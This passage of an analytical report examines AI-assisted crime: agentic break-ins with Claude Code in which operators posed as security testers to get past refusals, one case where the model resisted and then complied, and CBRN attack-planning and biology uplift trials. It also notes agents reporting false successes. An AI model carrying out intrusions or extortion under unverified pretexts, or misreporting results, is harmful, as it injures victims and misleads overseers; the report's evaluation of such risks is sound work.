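The best-documented crimes of this kind are break-ins to computer networks. People gave an agent a false reason for the work, and the agent did most of the hacking. None of these crimes was violent, but the agents faced real defenses instead of simulated tools, and some of what they did could also help someone prepare an attack on people.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

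In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. In December, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told Congress that most attempts had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* wrongly described the 30 targets as 30 breaches.

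The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Companies hire people to attack their networks and find weaknesses, so whether such an attack is a crime depends on the owner's permission. Claude had no way to check the operators' claims. They also hid the overall purpose from it, so each task looked routine. An unverified claim to be a researcher had a similar effect on the chatbots that Tech Against Terrorism tested.

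Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

The percentage of the hacking done by Claude leaves out much of the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed the agents, and that this was the hardest part. Suppose building it took 400 hours and the hacking would have taken people another 1,000. If Claude did 85 percent of the hacking, it did the equivalent of 850 of the 1,400 hours, or 61 percent of the whole job.

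Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second, which is at least hundreds of times slower. Even the corrected rate is a poor measure of how fast the crime progressed, since many requests may have been trivial. Two examples in the full report are a better measure. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, with five to twenty minutes of human review.

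Errors used up some of the time saved. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. This roughly matches the higher percentage, since a person who does only a tenth of the work himself can get through ten times as much. But the estimate lacks a measured baseline for what the operator could do without Claude.

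### What outsiders disputed

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with companies and research labs. That may have helped those organizations defend themselves, but the public still could not check the report's account.

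Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway. Hackers already used software that scans networks automatically, and Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. So even if the model automated a large share of the work, that is not enough to show that it made a large difference.

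The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had reacted to the report that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun meant that AI companies wanted rules that would favor them. Anthropic does have policy interests, and Graham used his testimony to argue for restricting AI chip exports to China. But Anthropic's own account also includes the failed break-ins and made-up passwords, which a company intent on exaggerating would have had reason to leave out.

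### Extortion, and a breach with better records

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal's standing instructions to Claude contained a cover story about authorized security testing.

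Claude made some of the decisions about how to enter networks and which data to take. It also analyzed victims' finances to set ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. The ransom notes printed in its report are simulations, so they are not direct evidence of what Claude wrote.

Anthropic has given two descriptions of how independently the agent acted in this case. Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic contrasted the case with the espionage campaign and said that in this case people had still been very much in the loop. Both descriptions can be true if Claude took part in every stage while the criminal directed it, but readers could easily take "end-to-end" to mean that he gave one order and waited.

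Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that a hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Researchers recovered records from servers he had controlled, so the evidence doesn't depend on a developer's account. The cybersecurity company Gambit Security found that the attacker had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the breach to a small group rather than one hacker, and reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records.

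The hacker told Claude the work was part of a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Claude at first resisted, objecting that a legitimate participant would not need to hide his actions, but it went ahead after the hacker changed his approach, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

The recovered records contain 1,088 prompts from the hacker, which led to 5,317 commands by the AI over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. The agent ran roughly 75 percent of the commands on the agencies' systems, according to TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability*. The hacker averaged about 120 prompts per agency, while the espionage group's operators made four to six critical decisions. These counts are not directly comparable because most prompts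 are not critical decisions. Anthropic gave no count of prompts for the espionage campaign, so the two cases may have been more alike than these counts make them appear.

### More operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and gained access to at least 14. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another theft, they took login data for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work.

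The activist broke into a third of his targets, while the espionage group broke into a handful of its 30. The activist's higher success rate isn't good evidence that agents had improved, because a campaign website may be much easier to break into than a large technology company.

Anthropic says AI has let individuals do work that once required teams of skilled hackers. But it didn't compare them with similar hackers working without a model, so it can't tell how much Claude sped up the work done in three hours. It also found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step, so an agent's independence is a poor predictor of the harm done.

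### Why an agent can retry a hack but not a bombing

In a computer crime, an agent can test its plan by carrying it out. It sends a command to the victim's system and uses the result to choose the next one. If a password is wrong, the login fails at once. GAO's investigators, by contrast, had to rely on site visits and expert opinion.

A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's 2026 report automated this kind of trial and error. Its agents tested the group's malicious software against security products and kept changing the software until the products no longer detected it.

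Retrying greatly improves an agent's odds of finishing a long task. In the earlier example, an agent with a 95 percent success rate per step finished a 30-step plot only 21 percent of the time. If it noticed each failure and got one more try with the same odds, it would get through each step 99.75 percent of the time and finish all 30 about 93 percent of the time (0.9975³⁰). An attacker can also improve his odds by targeting many victims. If he had a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of breaking into any one organization, and the attempts were independent, he would have a 96 percent chance of getting into at least one of 30 (1 − 0.9³⁰).

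These calculations assume that the agent detects its failures and that they do the attacker little harm. Neither is always true. Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed, and the espionage campaign's sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it within two weeks and ban the accounts. But by then the hackers had broken into several organizations, and losing an account is a much smaller setback than being arrested.

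A violent attacker usually has to buy materials, build or learn to use a weapon, travel and be at the scene. Each step takes time that a faster model can't save, such as the wait for a delivery, and each may draw the attention of a seller, a neighbor or the police. A failed attempt may injure him, alert the target or put him in prison.

Some preparation for violence happens on computers, and that part is more comparable to the hacking cases. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude and browser agents to gather prices for about 40 items per tender and draft letters to suppliers. The goods had both civilian and military uses. An agent could also shorten this kind of work in a violent plot, and a false pretext might get it to help, as happened in the hacking cases.

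Other steps still need a person. In a fraud that used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles, the operators hired people for the live video calls that Claude couldn't make. A violent attacker who wanted to avoid the physical work would need an accomplice, who might cheat him or go to the police.

The line between the two kinds of crime is less clear when a computer controls physical equipment. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but it reports no demonstration. If such an attack worked, the agent could do physical damage without anyone having to travel.

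### The closest cases to violence

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes no cyber or weapons case in which an agent carried out the steps of a violent attack. This is limited evidence that no such attack has happened, because the report covers only notable misuse of Claude that the company detected. Anthropic would not see an attack planned with another company's model, or with a model run on someone's own computer with its safeguards removed.

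The closest cases involve weapons development. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Claude could suggest a correction quickly, but the cell would have had to prepare and fire another rocket to test it. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell deployed a working weapon.

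In Russia, what appears to have been a small freelance team used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones, while people handled the hardware. The team designed the drones so that their own software, which included a small onboard language model, would choose targets, including people, and trigger detonation without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

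## Attack-planning trials that compared people with and without a model

Planning trials have a comparison group, which the hacking cases lacked. Researchers ask volunteers to plan the same imaginary attack, give only some of them a model, and have experts score the plans. Higher scores among those with the model are level 4 evidence. The trials described here concern biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which the major developers have set risk thresholds. None covered a shooting or an ordinary bombing.

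### Fifteen teams and seven weeks

RAND, a US research organization, ran one of the earliest trials, using two models from the summer of 2023 that are now far out of date. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 teams of researchers who played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack.

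The main comparison used twelve three-person teams. RAND wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams, one with only the internet and two with the internet and a model. Four biology experts and four security experts scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave provisional scores, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and scored the plans again.

Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This penalizes a plan that is strong on one measure and weak on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

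The teams with the internet alone averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time (*p* = 0.64). None of the plans rated as satisfactory on RAND's scale.

Twelve teams are too few to show that the models were useless. The 95 percent confidence interval from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. RAND nevertheless told general readers that the models were "no better than a simple Google search", a stronger claim than the data support.

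The teams also used models with safeguards. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the internet, and one team called it "really hard to jailbreak". The result is therefore only weak evidence of how much the models could have helped without their safeguards.

Results from the other three teams suggest that the choice of people mattered more than access to a model. Two teams had a model and operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. The third team, made up of skilled jailbreakers, scored highest, at 5.24, but its chat logs showed that the plan's quality came from careful reading of academic papers, not from the model. This team also finished late and skipped the experts' two-day meeting, where the other plans' scores fell by more than half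 a point on average. A drop of that size would have put it in second place.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial from the same period, of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Each person worked alone on five research tasks, using either only the internet or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, which may partly explain their larger gain. Walsh (2024) argued that policymakers should not treat either trial's findings as conclusive.

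### Ratios from small groups

By 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic describes one trial in the system card, or safety testing report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other participants also used a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

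| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

These percentages are shares of the available marks, not chances of obtaining a weapon. A ratio of 2.53 means that people earned about two and a half times as many marks. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, including the plans made with Opus 4.

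Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. But the control group averaged 25 percent and the maximum score was 100 percent, so the ratio in this trial could not exceed 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

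Opus 4's result was close to the lower threshold, and the groups were so small that it is hard to tell which side it fell on. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been about 2.9. A few weak or strong volunteers among eight to ten could easily cause a shift of that size. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out significant help to people with basic technical training, so as a precaution it released Opus 4 with stricter protections than its own threshold required.

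Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes this trial's design as similar to RAND's and attributes the different outcome to better models. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards, allowed two days instead of seven weeks, and used a different grading scheme, and any of these could have changed the result. The comparison among Anthropic's own models is more informative. Deloitte's grading put the ratio at 1.53 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the ratio rose by a full point within one series of trials.

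Anthropic's newer trials mostly involve people with more training. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 mistakes, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such mistakes and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol.

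Participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, compared with 5.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial. The newer model probably wasn't worse. A difference of one mistake is weak evidence because each group had only ten people, and the earlier group had four days to use its 16 hours while the later group had three.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. A novice could mistake that detail for progress.

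Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. No team worked without the model, so the reported uplift is only the teams' opinion of how much it helped them. A chemistry trial compared seven chemists who used Mythos 5 with a control group of three who used only the internet. Anthropic found significant uplift, but one unusually good or bad chemist could greatly shift the average of such a small control group.

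Anthropic now treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, though the company says it is hard to be fully confident that the model passes that threshold.

### Creating a plan and revising one

Amazon ran a much larger trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026 by researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, reports on 527 people who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531.) The paper does not name the model, which Amazon had not yet released. Participants knew it by an alias.

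The researchers wanted people with a little relevant knowledge, reasoning that a complete beginner could not act on a model's instructions and an expert would not need them. For the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants had to have passed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear scenario had no minimum, because ordinary physics courses teach little about its main task, acquiring and smuggling nuclear material.

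Each participant received a character to play, a target, a harmful agent and a budget. The chemical, biological and radiological plans had to aim to harm at least 100 people. The researchers divided the participants into three groups.

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plans with a search engine | Revises the same plan with the model |
| B | Plans with a search engine | Does not take part |
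| C | Plans with the model | Does not take part |

The researchers tested whether the model helps people create a plan ("generative uplift") by comparing the plans from group C with the first-day plans from groups A and B. They tested whether it helps people improve a plan they already have ("revisionist uplift") by comparing each group A plan with its earlier version.

A real attacker might use a model in either way, to work out the stages of an attack when they have no plan or to find flaws in a complete one. In at least one of the four domains, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

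The creation comparison is more trustworthy than the revision comparison because everyone in it had six hours. In the revision comparison, people used the model but also spent four more hours on their plans, and they might have improved them in that time with only a search engine. To separate the two effects, Amazon would have needed a fourth group that revised its plans without the model.

The additional hours may have raised some of the scores. Experts in terrorist operations estimated each plan's chance of successfully delivering the weapon. In the chemical domain, their estimates averaged 28 percent for revised plans and 17 percent for newly created ones. The gaps in the biological and radiological domains were 7 or 8 percentage points. Both kinds of plan involved the model, so access to it can't explain the difference. The extra time could explain it, but so could the model being better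 at criticizing an operation than at designing one.

The paper describes the study as a randomized trial. Its description of group assignment mentions an effort to balance participants' earlier experience with language models, but not the method of randomization. If the groups differed in another way, such as motivation, that could explain part of the creation result.

### Blinded graders

Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. At least two technical experts and two operational experts read each plan, and the researchers added another grader when the scores were far apart. The technical experts rated each stage's accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. The operational experts estimated the chance that the police or security services would stop the plot at each stage, and the chance that the attacker could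 carry out the non-scientific work. Both groups also estimated whether the whole plan would deliver the weapon and cause mass casualties.

Blinding keeps graders' opinions about AI from affecting their scores. It works only if the text doesn't reveal whether the writer used a model, so staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" before the experts saw the plans. All participants also wrote in the first person and followed the same form. These steps could not remove every trace of a model's style, and a grader who often reads such prose might have recognized it.

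Amazon also tried to keep fluent writing from earning extra marks by instructing graders not to penalize short bullet points if they covered the necessary steps. OpenAI had encountered this problem in its own trial, where people with GPT-4 wrote longer and more detailed answers. People who search the internet don't always write down everything they find, so differences in completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down.

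### When a gain counts as material

With hundreds of participants and dozens of scores, some differences between groups will be too small to matter and others will be due to chance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* sets a rule for which gains count as material uplift. The gain on at least one metric, such as the accuracy of one stage, must pass two tests in both the creation comparison and the revision comparison.

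One test is statistical significance at the 5 percent level with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. Without the correction, a researcher who made 20 independent comparisons of a useless model would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95²⁰). The correction would lower the threshold for each of those comparisons to 0.25 percent.

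The other test requires a gain of at least 10 percent of the scale's range, which is one point on an 11-point scale and 10 percentage points for an estimated probability.

In an invented example, plans made with a search engine average 4.0 for the accuracy of one stage. Group C, which had the model from the start, averages 5.3, a gain of 1.3 points. Group A averages 4.0 on the first day and 5.2 on the second, a gain of 1.2. If both gains are significant after the correction, the model has provided material uplift. The table shows how small differences in these results would change that conclusion.

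| Invented case | Gain in creation | Gain in revision | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both large and significant | 1.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Small gain in revision | 1.3 | 0.6 | No |
| Small gain in creation | 0.7 | 1.8 | No |
| Creation gain not significant | 1.3 | 1.2 | No |

The requirement to pass in both comparisons guards against false alarms, but it could also hide a real danger. In the second case, the model gives substantial help to anyone who uses it from the beginning. An attacker could get that help even though the model is less useful for revising a plan he wrote himself.

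In another respect the rule is lenient, because a gain at a single stage is enough to meet it. Graders judged each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. If a plan had five independent stages, each with a 70 percent chance of success, the whole plan would succeed about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). Raising one stage to 80 percent would satisfy the size test but raise the whole plan's chance only to about 19 percent.

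The size test also works badly for probabilities close to zero. Technical experts gave the biological plans made or revised with the model an average 7 percent chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties. Because both figures are below 10 percent, neither could be higher than the figure for plans made without the model by the 10 points the test requires. On these two metrics, the model could have multiplied the chance of success several times without passing the test. It could still have passed on accuracy, completeness or the chance of success at a particular stage.

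RAND's 12-team trial could barely rule out a gain that Amazon would have called material. Ten percent of the range of RAND's 9-point scale is 0.8 points, which is about the upper end of the confidence interval for the trial's result.

### Results by type of weapon

Only the radiological plans met the rule. The clearest gains were in the technical scores of plans that people made with the model. The researchers describe the result as slightly above the threshold.

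| Domain | Material uplift | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level | Chance of delivery, technical experts | Chance of delivery, operational experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 14% |

Graders rated the instructions in 69 percent of the model-assisted chemical plans as expert-level, about the same share as for the radiological plans, but the chemical plans showed no technical uplift. The expert-level rating covered only plans made with the model, so it has no baseline and can't establish uplift. People with a search engine may have found instructions of similar quality. The model did improve the operational side of existing chemical plans, by an amount close to the threshold. This gain comes from the revision comparison, so the four additional hours may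 account for some of it.

Participants exchanged 27,766 prompts and responses with the model, about 79 for each of the 353 plans that involved it. Failure to use the model is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of material uplift in three domains.

Amazon also judged whether the plans were reliable by comparing them with historical plots. For chemical weapons, 214 of 387 recorded plots led to the use of the agent, so the researchers set the threshold for delivery at 55 percent. For radiological weapons, 3 of 42 did, which gave a threshold of 7 percent. The radiological plans passed with an average rating of 23 percent, but a chemical plan with the same rating would have fallen far short. Passing therefore means that experts rated a plan above the historical record for that kind of weapon, not that the plan would probably work.

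After these results, Amazon trained the model further on examples aimed at the kinds of help it had given, and updated the system that screens its conversations. When Amazon repeated the test, the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The paper gives no scores or group sizes for the retest, and a smaller retest would be less likely to find a significant difference even if the model were unchanged.

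The retest also does not show what had changed. If the model still knows the material but now refuses to discuss it, ordinary participants would get no uplift, but someone with a working jailbreak might get the old answers back. To measure that risk, Amazon would have to repeat the trial with participants trained to bypass the new safeguards.

### What the scores can support

Nobody carried out any of the plans in these trials, so the probabilities are expert guesses, and the experts often disagreed. Amazon's technical experts put the chance that a model-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6 percent on average, while its operational experts put it at 19.6 percent. The two groups may have been thinking about different obstacles. Amazon cautiously used the lower average in its reliability test, but it can't show which group was more accurate.

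The radiological estimates also look high compared with the historical record. Experts gave these plans a 21 percent chance of causing mass casualties, although none of the 42 recorded plots harmed as many as 100 people. The plotters may have had worse plans or more modest aims. The experts may also have underestimated how much can go wrong because the plans they read were complete and orderly. If they overestimated every plan's chances equally, the comparison between groups still holds, but the percentages are poor forecasts.

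Amazon assigned the target and the agent, which made the plans easier to compare but meant the trial could not measure whether a model helps with those choices. They come early and can determine whether a plot makes any progress. A novice working alone might pick something far beyond his ability and waste months on it. A model might steer him towards a more realistic choice, or might encourage the bad one, as Anthropic's graders observed.

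The staff who ran the sessions may have narrowed the gap between the groups. They checked that each plan was complete before the participant left and that its content fitted the assigned budget. These checks probably helped the groups without the model more, because a person working alone with a search engine is more likely to leave something out. An attacker would not have these checks unless he used the model for them.

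Amazon's sessions also lasted only six hours. That may be too little time for a person with a search engine to find and understand scattered material, which would make the model look more useful than it would be over several weeks. But short sessions could instead understate the model's usefulness, because someone who used it for weeks could learn to ask better questions and return to it whenever he got stuck. RAND allowed far more time and found no benefit, but its models were three years older than Amazon's.

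Developers ran or paid for all the trials since 2024 described here, and each chose the threshold for judging its own product. Amazon has a commercial interest in finding that a model is safe to release. It used blinded graders and a rule chosen in advance, which limit how far that interest could affect the scores, and it published an unfavorable result. But outsiders can't repeat the test because the paper doesn't name the model, and they can't verify the successful retest.

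### Whether the model made planning faster

Most of these trials could not detect a difference in speed, because they gave everyone the same amount of time. RAND set a limit of 80 hours per person, Anthropic allowed up to two days or 16 hours, and Amazon fixed the length of its sessions. These trials measured how good each plan was when time ran out. If the plans made with a model were better, people with the model presumably reached a given quality sooner, but the scores don't show how much sooner.

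OpenAI timed its 100 participants and found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes on average, with or without the model. People with GPT-4 may have saved some time and used it to write longer answers. The result is nearly three years old, and that version of GPT-4 could not search the web.

One of RAND's teams said that its model "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the published literature. Another thought that its model might have slowed it down, because the team had to check inconsistent answers.

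A more recent estimate of the time saved is much larger. In an exercise described in its June 2026 system card, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a language model expert and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defense against a crop disease using Claude Mythos 5. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 eight-hour days without AI tools, or about 36 times as long. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outscored all three pairs with one.

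The pairs' 16 hours were real, but no pair attempted the task without AI, so the 72.5 days is a guess based on graders' estimates that ranged from 40 to 95 days. GAO's claim that chatbots cut weeks or months of planning to hours has the same weakness. The graders' guess is better informed because they were specialists judging a particular piece of work, but people are often wrong about how long a complicated project will take.

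Researchers could measure the time a model saves directly, without much difficulty, by collecting each participant's draft every hour and having blinded experts grade all the drafts. If people with a model reached a certain score after two hours and people with a search engine reached it after six, planning to that standard would be three times as fast with the model. The trial would have to let participants continue for days, because some people without a model might take that long to reach the same score.

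### What a trial on conventional violence would need

These results don't transfer easily to shootings, stabbings or simple bombings. Mass-casualty weapons require scientific knowledge that most people lack and a model could supply. Many conventional attacks need much less expertise, and a person with a search engine might already produce a workable plan. If the control group averaged 9.3 on a scale that ends at 10, no model could achieve the one-point gain that Amazon's rule requires, so the trial would find no material uplift however much the model helped.

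A better trial would measure outcomes that a model could still change, such as the time to reach a workable plan, the number of mistakes that would expose the attacker, and the share of people who give up. Amazon's operational scores for avoiding the police would carry over to such a trial more readily than its scores for scientific accuracy. The graders would have to be people such as police officers, bomb technicians and security managers.

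People without any scientific training would be of most interest in a trial on conventional violence, but Amazon excluded them from three of its four domains because they could not have used the instructions. Participants would also need to choose their own target and date, since GAO's chatbots supplied some of those details. An invented town with its own maps, events and news reports would let them do this without producing a plan for a real place, although it would make their use of a real search engine less realistic.

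Such a trial would probably have to be large, because the expected difference is smaller. Suppose experts would rate 60 percent of plans made without a model as workable, and 70 percent of plans made with one. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Amazon had 35 to 49 people in each group, and RAND's main comparison had four teams without a model and eight with one.

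## From written instructions to finished work: trials with novices in biology

The attack-planning trials ended with written plans, but two studies from 2026 also looked at laboratory work. Both compared biology novices who had leading models from 2025 with novices who had only the internet. The models helped a lot with answering questions and writing code at a computer, but much less, if at all, with growing cells and assembling DNA in a laboratory.

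### Novices at a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, worked through six of the sets over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without models.

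The questions in the six shorter sets were mostly practical, such as why an experiment with a virus had failed. People had 90 minutes to six hours per question. In three of the sets, each question came with several statements, and people had to select all the true ones and no others to be marked correct. Someone guessing at random on five statements would succeed about 3 percent of the time (1/2⁵). The longer tasks included a six-part exercise in virus design, which could take up to 13 hours, and programming a laboratory robot.

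Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. They describe it as 4.16 times as high, but that figure is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the virology troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5 percent with the internet alone and 28 percent with models, while experts without models scored 22 percent.

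Novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology questions. The result therefore doesn't show that a novice with a model can match an expert who has the same time.

Models working alone often did even better than novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 percent by itself, while novices with models scored 25 percent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and they may have rejected correct ones. On questions like these, the score mainly reflects how accurate the model is and whether the person accepts its answers.

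The 13-hour exercise was the exception. Participants scored 58 percent with the internet alone and 53 percent with models, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so much of the work was reading it. About 15 people took part, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the result suggests that a model helps less when a person already has a good source.

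The safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. In an automated reading of their notes, about 90 percent of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, but the instructions for the notes didn't ask about refusals. When the researchers gave the 13-hour exercise to four models directly, two refused most or all of it. Participants had several models to choose from, so they could switch when one refused.

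People in both groups were also overconfident. When participants with models said they were completely certain, they were correct about 45 percent of the time. In a laboratory, a confident mistake can waste several days.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest randomized trial so far of whether models help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help without that layer of protection.

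Participants received goals but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the five tasks formed the core workflow, a harmless stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The success rates below come from the paper and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

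| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the trial's main result. Five people completed the core workflow with the internet alone and four completed it with models, so the trial found no evidence that the models helped (*P* = 0.759).

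With so few completions, one or two people can change the conclusion. If one more person with models had finished and one fewer without them, the rates would have been 6.5 and 5.3 percent, and the models would have appeared to help. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

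Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, with rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. A trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36 percent of the time at the success rate they observed in the internet-only group. The main result is evidence against a very large effect, but it can't show that the models were useless.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that models would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4. Given the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval), and an 85.5 percent probability that it is above 1. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so its result deserves less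 weight than that of a planned analysis.

For the whole core workflow, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. From a baseline of 6.6 percent, that ratio would mean about two more successes for every 100 people who try, or about nine more at the top of the interval.

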